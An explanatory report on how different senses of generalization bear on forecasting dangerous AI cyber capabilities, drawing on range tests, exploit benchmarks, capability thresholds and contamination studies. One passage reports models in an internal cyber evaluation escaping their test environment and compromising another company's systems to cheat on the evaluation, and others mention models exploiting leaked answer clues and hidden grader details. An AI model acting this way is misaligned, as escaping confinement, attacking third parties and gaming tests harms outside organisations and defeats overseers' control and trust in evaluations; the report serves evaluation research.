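# Which senses of generalization matter for forecasting dangerous AI capabilities

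## What a dangerous-capability forecast is, and four senses of generalization

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted against its operators' wishes. Examples include breaking into well-defended computer networks and helping a novice make a pathogen. A dangerous-capability forecast is a claim that some model will have such an ability by a given date, or that no model will. For example, someone might forecast that by the end of 2026, an AI model will compromise a hardened company network without human help. A hardened network is one whose owners have fixed the weaknesses they know of and follow good defensive practice.

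Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a forecast of this kind has to assume something about how models generalize, meaning how they perform on things that differ from their training data. People who use that word assume quite different things. Suppose four of them had judged the forecast in April 2026. That month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI, 2026).

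An analyst who follows test scores might accept the forecast, because models keep solving new practice networks of the kinds they trained on, and a hardened network looks like a harder version of the same problem. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems, might reject it because the model has each skill that a break-in needs but loses track of the task when it has to combine them. A machine-learning researcher might reject it because the designers of the practice networks planted a way into each one, and a network without a planted way in is a different kind of problem. An engineer at an AI company might agree with the researcher about the current model but still accept the forecast, because the model could learn the rest from a few dozen worked examples.

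All four would say they were judging how well the model generalizes, but evidence that changes one person's judgment may not change the others'. Better scores on practice networks would make the analyst more confident that the model generalizes well, but would matter little to the penetration tester, who never doubted that the model had the separate skills.

The forecast came true, at least on a simulated network. On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attack skills). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an enterprise network whose design had gone through a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12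 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, and a set-up error gave them some extra access at the start. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer."

It is harder to tell which of the four assumptions the forecast had depended on. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Their skill may have transferred to an unfamiliar kind of problem, but the behaviour fits equally well with training that had come to include such problems, and outsiders cannot inspect that training. If OpenAI's models had practised on similar networks, their success gives a forecaster only weak evidence about how they would perform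 on, say, a factory's control systems, and somewhat stronger evidence if they had not.

### What goes into training

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a large body of text and code, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, so that it predicts the next piece of text better. Most of the model's broad knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts problems whose solutions a program can verify, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This method suits code and mathematics well. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the ease of checking such skills as one reason cyber threats have materialized faster than others.

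After training, a user steers the model with a prompt, the text it receives as input, which may include examples of the task. A prompt does not change the model's parameters. Testers measure a model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method.

The model's training distribution is the range of material it was trained on in these stages and how often each kind appeared. Pretraining may have included thousands of articles about network intrusions even though reinforcement learning never included carrying one out, so whether the model has "seen" the task depends on which stage one means. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI could lead to catastrophe, makes the related point that a task can be unfamiliar to the user, or missing from the explicit training objective, and still closely resemble pretraining material.

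### The four senses

Let P be the training distribution, where P(x) is how often a task x, or something essentially like it, turns up in training. Let Q be the distribution of tasks on which we want to know how well the model will do. In a forecast, these tasks are the real work specified in the forecast. The error on Q is the chance that the model fails at a random task from Q.

In-distribution generalization is success on new examples of the kinds of task covered in training (Q = P). A cook who has made two hundred omelettes makes another one with different eggs. A model trained on thousands of practice networks from one generating program breaks into a new network from the same program. The examples have to be new because otherwise memory would be enough. Since the training and test examples come from the same source, the failure rate on a held-out sample estimates the failure rate on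 all of Q. With 100 independent test tasks, the standard error is at most five percentage points. This reasoning no longer applies when the forecast concerns a Q that nobody has sampled from.

Compositional generalization is success on new combinations of parts or skills that the model has met separately. Suppose a task needs two parts, a and b. Some training tasks include a and others include b, so P(a) > 0 and P(b) > 0, but none includes both, so P(a, b) = 0. Q consists of tasks that need both. For example, a cook who can poach an egg and make hollandaise sauce, but has never done both for one dish, now has to make eggs Benedict. Similarly, a model that has practised getting into a single machine and, in separate exercises, finding its way around a network from the inside now has to do both in one operation. Combining the parts is also a skill, since the cook must have the sauce ready when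 the eggs are done. If training never covered that skill, the task needs a part that the model has not met.

In out-of-distribution transfer, the model succeeds at kinds of task, or in domains, that its training did not cover. Q puts its weight where P(x) is zero or close to it, and P also lacks at least some of the parts the task needs. For example, our cook, who has only worked at the stove, bakes a loaf of bread. Skills such as weighing and judging heat carry over, but the cook has never learned the feel of dough. Similarly, a model that has practised only on office networks might be tested on a factory's control system. Machine-learning papers often call recombination "out-of-distribution" too, since Q differs from P in both cases. The distinction is useful because a tester can check familiar parts one by one and then check how they combine, but has nothing comparable to check when a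 part is missing. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how far outside P a task lies, so this is largely a matter of judgement.

Few-shot adaptation is how quickly a model's error on Q falls as it receives examples from Q. Let e(k) be the error after k examples, given either in the prompt or through further training. Adaptation is good if e(k) drops to an acceptable level while k is still small. The cook's first loaf is inedible, but after watching a baker make three, the cook produces a decent one, so e(0) is high and e(3) is low. Likewise, a model might fail against the factory system with no examples and succeed after a handful of worked cases. A forecast that rests on this sense can therefore be correct about a model that has failed every test so far, if the testers supplied no examples. The size of k matters because anyone can paste twenty examples into a prompt, but gathering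 twenty thousand requires a data-collection project.

Published cyber results show that these quantities can differ widely. AISI runs a suite of 95 narrow tasks alongside its ranges. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average but completed the 32-step attack on the weakly defended network in only 2 of 10 attempts. The contrast is sharper in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular. On separate tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100% in network attack simulation, and 85% and 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation. Both averaged about 50% on evading detection. On these scores alone, GPT-5.6 Sol looks nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra, but it failed every run on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished.

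Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and AISI probably used "hardened" for different targets, which would explain why their findings appear to conflict. If so, they were measuring error on two different Qs.

### Two older classifications

Researchers were classifying kinds of generalization well before the forecast about the hardened network. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 449 papers on language-processing models, containing 619 experiments, and described each experiment along five axes: the researchers' motive, the type of generalization, how the test data differed from the training data, the source of that difference, and the stage of training at which it arose. The review distinguishes six types of generalization: compositional,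 defined much as above; structural, which concerns new grammatical forms; generalization across tasks, across languages and across domains; and robustness, meaning not depending on accidental patterns in the training data.

Their treatment of the difference between training and test data is finer than a bare comparison of P with Q. They split the probability of an input x together with its correct answer y into two factors:

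p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

In a covariate shift, only p(x) changes, so the mix of inputs is new but the right answer to any given input stays the same. In a label shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. For example, "it doesn't run" is negative in a software review and positive in a mascara review. In a full shift, both change. In the network forecast, unfamiliar software on a target is a covariate shift. If defenders have turned a familiar weak point into a decoy, that is a label shift, because the move that used to be right is now wrong, and more practice of the old sort would make the model worse.

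Hupkes and colleagues classify generalization differently from the four senses used here. They exclude the case Q = P, which ordinary testing already covers. Their task, language and domain types each cover part of what this report calls out-of-distribution transfer. They treat few-shot adaptation as one way of testing generalization across tasks, not as a separate type. Their "assumed shift" category has no counterpart among the four senses and is probably the most useful one for a forecaster. It covers differences between training and test data that researchers take for granted without verifying them, in some cases because they have no access to the training data. Most outside tests of commercial models for dangerous capabilities would belong in this category.

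Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, ranks kinds of generalization by how unfamiliar the new situations are. Local generalization, which matches the in-distribution sense, means handling new points from a known distribution, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalization means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's example is a robot that enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, Chollet saw it only in humans and possibly other intelligent species.

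This scale has no separate category for recombination. A robot making coffee in a strange kitchen may only have to combine familiar steps, such as opening cupboards and boiling water, or it may have to use a kind of machine it has never encountered. The scale counts both as broad generalization, so a forecaster who is told that a model "generalizes broadly" still has to ask whether it recombined familiar skills or handled something new.

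Chollet adds two ideas that the P and Q notation does not capture. The first is that whether a situation is new depends on whose experience counts. It may be new to the system but not to its developer, who foresaw it and built in the answer. Chollet therefore separates "system-centric" generalization, which requires the situation to be new to the system, from "developer-aware" generalization, which requires it to be new to both. This matters for forecasts because a company that expects demand for a skill can write practice tasks for it, which moves the skill from Q into P before anyone runs a test.

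The other idea is that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. Skill alone is then little evidence of intelligence, since developers can reach any level of skill with unlimited training data. The curve e(k) is similar to Chollet's measure, but it counts only the k examples supplied at the end, while Chollet's measure also counts the knowledge and experience the system already had. A model that learns a task from three examples after pretraining on a vast body of text therefore looks efficient by e(k) but may look inefficient by Chollet's measure.

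A skill that a model acquires through extensive training can do as much damage as one it learns efficiently. Inefficient learning is therefore a weak reason to expect that a model will never break into hardened networks. It is a better reason where training examples are scarce or expensive to produce.

### The model's generalization and the forecaster's

A model generalizes from its training to a task, and a forecaster generalizes from the models and tasks that people have measured to those they have not. These models and tasks can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each model, in order of release, and a column for each task. Test results fill some of the cells. A forecast is a guess about an empty cell, usually in a row for a model that nobody has built.

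One way to forecast capabilities is to extend the past trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability scale and finds that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It projects that they will reach about 4.4 units by October 2028 if this trend continues. The paper calls this forecast naive because the method ignores what drives the trend, which could slow down, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research.

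Another way is to work across the columns. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) starts from the problem that studies of uplift (how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it) can take months, while new models appear far more often. It proposes to predict the uplift U for a new model from its benchmark scores BM:

U ≈ β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ

The weights β would come from older models that have both benchmark scores and an uplift study. The proposal sensibly allows that the benchmarks that predict biological risk may differ from those that predict cyber risk. Its weakness is that there are only a few uplift studies to fit and many benchmarks to choose from, so many different sets of weights would fit the past data equally well but give different predictions for the next model.

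Interpreting a single test involves similar hidden assumptions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) identifies two in the common practice of asking a model how it would behave in a described scenario. "Situation-generalization" is the evaluator's assumption that behaviour in some situations indicates behaviour in the other real situations that matter. "Scaffold-generalization" is the assumption that the bare model's answers indicate what it will do inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and lets it act. Both are inferences a person makes about a model, and they can be wrong even if the model itself generalizes well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for much the same problem, that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

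A model can generalize poorly while a forecaster's predictions generalize well, and the reverse can also happen. If models never transferred anything between tasks and developers trained them on every valuable task in turn, a forecaster who extended the trend in scores would do well, even though the models generalized only in the narrowest sense. Zero Energy may be an example of the reverse. Whatever the models did there, they did it consistently, but the people who had built the range and tested the earlier models expected the range to last much longer.

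### Capability and propensity

The forecast about the hardened network is ambiguous. "Will compromise" could mean that a model would be able to do it on instruction, or that it would in fact do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the usual distinction between capabilities and propensities. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed at a task if it tried, while its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. A model that could guide someone towards a biological weapon but tends not to do so has the capability without the propensity.

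AISI switched the safeguards off on Zero Energy because it was measuring capability, so its results do not describe how the public version responds to a user who asks for an attack. Most dangerous-capability forecasts are also about capability, and the four senses above apply to them. Propensities raise their own questions of generalization, such as whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses them in settings unlike its training. A model may keep its skills in a new setting without keeping its restraint.

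CSIS notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, as when it obediently helps a criminal, and misaligned without being dangerous. An incident in July 2026 involved both danger and misalignment. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A forecast about capability alone would have covered whether the models could do this, but not whether they would pick a real company as the target.

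In the CSIS account, an impressive skill is a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does depends on who is using it. For example, sophisticated laboratory guidance may help a trained expert with a laboratory a good deal, but it does little for someone without one.

### Who makes these forecasts, and what depends on them

Developers are the first to make dangerous-capability forecasts, often in a hurry. On August 7, 2026, a few days after internal tests of the model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the top cyber level in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, monitored all of the model's agentic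 uses, including training and evaluation, and committed to having government agencies and selected safety organizations test it. OpenAI was acting on a forecast of what fuller testing would find, based on preliminary evidence. It extrapolated from internal evaluations and expert opinion to how the model would perform against real, hardened systems.

Government institutes make such judgements as well. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly examined the model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Their findings also influence organizations that have no say over any model. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience at once, which means spending money on defence because of what a model did on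 a simulated network.

Companies also increasingly rely on private evaluators to test models before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Evaluators who lack information about the training data can measure the error on a chosen Q quite well, but they don't know how Q relates to P, so they can't tell which sense of generalization the result supports.

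## Stating the forecast and comparing the task with the training data

Before extrapolating, a forecaster has to specify Q, the tasks the forecast is about, and then estimate how far Q is from the training distribution P. Specifying Q takes careful wording. Estimating the distance is harder because the companies that build the strongest models keep most of their training data secret.

### Wording a forecast so that someone can score it

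In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory" in cybersecurity. A company can plan around that forecast, but nobody could score it because it doesn't specify a task, a level of success or a date. A forecast that someone could score might be that by June 30, 2027, a model will use unreported flaws to take control of an up-to-date desktop browser in at least 10 of 20 attempts. The model would have ordinary security-research tools, at most $5,000 of computing per attempt and no human hints, and all the browser's normal protections would be switched on.

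Each of these details can change the outcome. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript code in Google's Chrome browser. It measured how far each model got towards arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run instructions of the attacker's choosing. Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved this on 18 flaws in at least one of three runs. It typically succeeded in two of the three runs on those flaws, so its count would have been lower under a forecast that required success in every run.

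The software around the model mattered too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never achieved code execution in the researchers' standard set-up, but did so on one flaw when it ran inside Codex, the company's coding tool. With automatic reminders partway through a run, GPT-5.5 reached an intermediate stage on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 instead of 16.

The target's protections also matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which Astra compromised a widely used browser after 29 hours, without any ideas from the supervising experts. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Judges could disagree about whether a forecast that said only "a browser" came true at hour 29 or hour 41.

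### The "Critical" cyber threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer names in advance and ties to extra precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development.

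A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model, given tools, can build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is that the model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking "hardened" targets. Most of these phrases involve an assumption about generalization, and several can be read in more than one way.

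| Phrase | Sense of generalization it assumes | What the forecaster has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| "zero-day" | In-distribution, if the new flaw is of a familiar type | Whether flaws of familiar types count |
| "all severity levels" | In-distribution, including the rare and difficult cases | How many of the most severe flaws are enough |
| "many" | Out-of-distribution transfer, if some systems are of kinds that training did not cover | How many systems, and of how many kinds |
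| "hardened" | Compositional, if the model must chain several flaws; transfer, if the defences are unfamiliar | Which protections are on, and whether anyone is defending |
| "end-to-end" | Compositional | Where the attack starts and ends |
| "novel" | Transfer, or compositional if a new arrangement of known steps counts | To whom the strategy must be new |
| only a high-level goal | Compositional, since the model has to plan the steps; leaves no room for worked examples in the prompt | Whether earlier fine-tuning on examples is allowed |

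The framework specifies "novel" cyber operations on the grounds that new kinds of operation are the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. An operation that combines old steps in a new way could still be new to defenders, and so count as novel in this sense. A forecaster who takes "novel" to mean "unlike anything in training" therefore requires more novelty than an operation needs to cause the harm.

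The verdict on Astra depended partly on how "hardened" and "many" were read. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached Critical, citing benchmark results and working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware but none at the "Elite" level. Astra succeeded against a common browser's JavaScript engine, but only with the browser's content sandbox, which confines malicious code, switched off. A reader who takes "hardened" in Irregular's stricter sense would not find the threshold met on Irregular's evidence. Under either reading, the forecaster still has to generalize from a handful of compromised products to "many" systems. The framework permits this because it lets OpenAI's reviewers use holistic judgment as well as test scores.

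The biological thresholds depend on similar wording. A model reaches High if it can help a novice create a known threat, and one way to reach Critical is to help an expert develop a novel one. Forecasters should also record which version of the framework they mean, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting it.

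### "Can" and "cannot" claims

Suppose R is the set of all routes by which someone might get a model to do the task: every combination of prompt, tools, computing budget, fine-tuning and plan of attack. Let s(r) be the success rate by route r, and t the rate that the forecast requires. The two kinds of claim are then:

- "can": for at least one r in R, s(r) ≥ t
- "cannot": for every r in R, s(r) < t

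One demonstration is enough to prove a "can" claim about a single target, while a claim about "many" targets takes many demonstrations. Repeated failures can't prove a "cannot" claim, because R contains routes that nobody has tried. When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, it withdrew a "cannot" claim without making a "can" claim. It made the "can" claim on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), once it had working attacks to cite.

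The two claims therefore depend on different senses of generalization. A "can" forecast is correct if the model generalizes in any one sense that is enough for the task. If a developer is likely to train on the task, in-distribution generalization is enough, and it hardly matters whether the model would have transferred the skill without that training. A "cannot" forecast is correct only if the model fails to recombine what it knows, to transfer skill from elsewhere, and to learn the task when someone fine-tunes it on a few hundred examples. It also depends on no developer adding the task to training before the forecast date.

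Experts have wrongly ruled out some ways a model could succeed. Lee and Brumley report that experienced exploit researchers expected models to stall well below the level that Mythos Preview reached. Mythos Preview carried out one attack that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same flaw had privately rejected as too complex to work reliably. OpenAI's framework accordingly treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

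OpenAI does not always apply that caution. It concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology because the model fell short of the Critical mark on all four of the company's current tests of advanced biological design. This "cannot" claim rests on four proxies. OpenAI did rule out refusals as the explanation for the scores by also testing a version trained not to refuse, which scored about the same. Testing more routes makes a "cannot" claim more credible, especially if the model fails at the same step on all of them and someone can explain why other routes would need that step too.

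### Judging distance when the training data are secret

A forecaster may not be able to learn from the developer whether training covered a task. OpenAI's system card describes Astra's training data as diverse datasets that the company filtered, in part to reduce personal information. A forecaster cannot tell from this how many browser exploits the data included. Developers may not know what their data contains either. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, copied word for word into the reinforcement-learning data. The Olmo team had filtered its data for test questions and had reported ZebraLogic scores. It has since fixed the error.

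This is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Developers usually look for it by searching for shared strings of text, which misses paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test item but contain enough information for a model to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in a test from the competitive-programming site CodeForces. The best single filter they tried removed 6.5% of the duplicates.

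They then fine-tuned models with such duplicates mixed in at the rate they estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000. On a test of reasoning about short stories, scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on questions whose duplicates the models had not seen. Such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, though those tests were imperfect because Olmo 3 scored near chance on one. A score can therefore rise through real but very narrow in-distribution generalization, even when the training data contains no copied answers that a search could find.

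Outsiders who cannot search the training data can look for signs of recall in what a model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when researchers let Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base keep writing after it had answered a programming question, it wrote out the next four questions in the test with their reference answers, including a typing error from the original. Across many runs, it reproduced 96% of that test. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of four models. In another case, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that a hidden grading program checked, although those ranges were not in the task.

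Recalling specific details of a benchmark is strong evidence that a model saw it in training, but failing to recall them is only weak evidence that it didn't. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) finds that no current method can reliably identify which part of a benchmark a model trained on. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a finding that depends on the detection method and the tester's access.

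Questions written after a model's training cutoff cannot have leaked word for word into its training data. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models did worse on medical cases published after their cutoff, but the largest drop was only about 4%, and outdated medical knowledge could also cause a drop. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden fall on newer programming problems for six models, and *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent fall on newer exam papers. So leaked answers do not always account for much of a high score. But recent questions can still be of a familiar kind, as when a medical exam from 2026 contains much the same sort of questions as one from 2020.

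Testers can also change the wording, numbers or requirements of a familiar question. For a test called MaxxBench, researchers altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models kept most of their performance. The changes may have caused part of the drop by making tasks harder, so a careful tester would have people attempt both versions to compare their difficulty.

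Finally, testers can keep their questions private. The translation benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) does this, which makes its results harder for other researchers to reproduce. Private questions can still be of a familiar kind. OpenAI tested Astra on SRE-Bench, whose 262 tasks come from 19 privately developed programs, and the model solved 88% of the tasks at the first attempt. Private tests can also contain clues to their answers. In one of OpenAI's unpublished protein tests, the name of a variable revealed how many correct answers each question had, and some interim versions of the model detected this.

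### ExploitBench and its rebuilt version

In May 2026, Mythos Preview had the best result on ExploitBench, with 18 of 41 flaws, and none of the eight public models achieved code execution in the standard set-up. By September, Astra had scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

People had published write-ups of the flaws, and Lee and Brumley foresaw that models might copy them. Their grading program rearranges the target's memory for every check, so an attack with memory addresses copied from a write-up fails. It gave no credit to the 429 submissions that contained fixed addresses. But the models did use memorized techniques, much as a human specialist would, and Lee and Brumley do not claim to have ruled out memorization.

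OpenAI found a clear case of recall in Astra's runs. The model failed to build a working attack from the flaw and patch it was given. It then recalled a different published flaw that was also present in the target and used it to achieve code execution. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on this set of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 78.5% on the public test.

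The two percentages measure different things, so the 61-point drop doesn't show how much of Astra's score came from memory. On the public test, OpenAI counts a model's best progress on each flaw over five attempts and gives partial credit. For the new set, it reports rates of code execution. The 39.0% is presumably an average over repeated attempts, because the share of the 20 flaws exploited at least once would be a multiple of 5%.

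The choice of measure could account for much of the drop. If Astra had an independent 39% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, it would exploit about 92% of the flaws at least once in five attempts, since 1 − 0.61⁵ ≈ 0.92. If it instead always succeeded on some flaws and never on the others, the figure would stay at 39% however many attempts it had. The true figure for five attempts is probably between 39% and 92%.

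The new items may also be harder. The public test uses V8 on its own, while the new one also includes official Chrome releases. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may not allow code execution, in which case even a perfect attacker would score below 100%. Newer software versions may contain protections that defeat older techniques. The limit on run length also affected the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which rose from 5.5% to 11.5% when the model hit the limit less often.

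Several tests would help to separate these explanations. OpenAI could start by scoring both sets in the same way, against the same kind of target. To check for the effect of software versions, testers could put old flaws back into a current release. If Astra still exploited them, the new protections would not explain the drop. To separate memory from difficulty, they could compare Astra with a model B whose training ended before anyone disclosed the old flaws:

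excess drop = (Astra_old − Astra_new) − (B_old − B_new)

Harder items lower both models' scores, so a larger drop for Astra would suggest that it had relied on memory. But any model with such an early cutoff is probably too weak to score on either set. A more practical comparison would test Astra and a successor on the June–August flaws and on a set disclosed after the successor's cutoff. The successor's training data may include the June–August flaws, so if it leads Astra by much more on those than on the later set, exposure probably explains part of that lead.

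Until someone runs such tests, the size of the drop is poor evidence of how much Astra memorized. The 39% result is more useful on its own. Astra could not have memorized published attacks on these flaws, yet it still turned many of the flaws into working attacks and found two unknown flaws. This strongly supports a "can" claim about V8, but it supports a claim about other kinds of software much more weakly.

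### Does "out of distribution" have a boundary?

One could call the rebuilt test out-of-distribution, because the flaws are new, or in-distribution, because the engine and the kind of task are old. Some people conclude that the distinction is meaningless for models trained on much of the internet. Under a strict definition, every task is outside P, because almost any long prompt is a string of words that has never occurred before. The internet also touches on nearly every subject, so a looser definition would put every task inside P. One could try to measure a text's distance from P by how low a probability a model assigns to it, but that is close to circular, because it uses the model's own predictions to define which tasks are unfamiliar to the model.

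In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, the blogger shash42 argues that people should stop treating "out of distribution" as a discrete, static category and instead ask how far a model can extrapolate from what it has seen. The post adds that developers no longer need a test's questions to train for it, because they can produce suitable data from a description of the test. Any boundary between in and out of distribution would therefore move whenever a developer started training for a new test.

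The objection is right about a yes-or-no label. It does not prevent a forecaster from comparing tasks one dimension at a time, as here for Astra:

| Dimension | Public ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set | First "Critical" condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Public by May 2026 | Disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff | Unknown to the software's makers |
| What the model receives | A description and the patch | A specified flaw | No human help |
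| The software | V8 on its own | V8 and official Chrome releases | Many critical systems |

In the first and third rows, the rebuilt set is closer to the threshold than the public test is, but in the third row it is still far away. Testers can sometimes measure how much a change along one dimension affects performance. Changing the requirements of familiar programming tasks lowered two models' scores by 13 to 16 points, and restoring a browser's missing protections added 12 hours to Astra's work. Under a practical test of closeness from Spiesberger and colleagues, a training item duplicates a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item.

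Choosing the dimensions still takes judgement, and two changes together may be harder than the sum of their separate difficulties. But forecasters who disagree about one row can design a test that varies only that row, which they can't do if they disagree about whether the task as a whole is out of distribution. Forecasters can also use the rows to identify which sense of generalization a forecast needs. It needs compositional generalization if each row is familiar but the combination is new, and transfer or learning from examples if some row has no counterpart in training.

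## Extending a trend on familiar kinds of task

When a task resembles familiar ones in every respect compared, a forecaster can extend a trend by plotting the best result at each date, fitting a curve and reading off its value at the date being forecast.

This method assumes very little about how models generalize. The tasks in the forecast have to be similar to those used to measure the trend, and whatever has been improving the results has to keep improving them at the same pace. Models don't have to transfer anything between tasks if developers keep training them on those kinds of task, but the trend can't be used to predict performance on tasks that developers neglect.

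### From training loss to task scores

The first trends that researchers could extend with any precision were in training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size, training data and computing. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

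L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. They estimated α at 0.34, so doubling the parameters cuts the middle term by about a fifth. With such a formula, a developer can predict the loss of an expensive training run from cheap ones.

Scores on particular tasks were much harder to predict. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, which means nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

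Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p. If only a fully correct answer counts, the score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, this score goes from 3% to 59%, while a score that gave credit for each digit would rise steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring methods, both of which can have this effect.

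They were right about many of the jumps, but a forecaster can't always choose a smoother measure. For example, an attack that gets most of the way into a network has still failed. Partial credit helps if someone has recorded it for earlier models and knows how it relates to full success. Some jumps also remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring.

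Predicting abilities from loss remains the weak point. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

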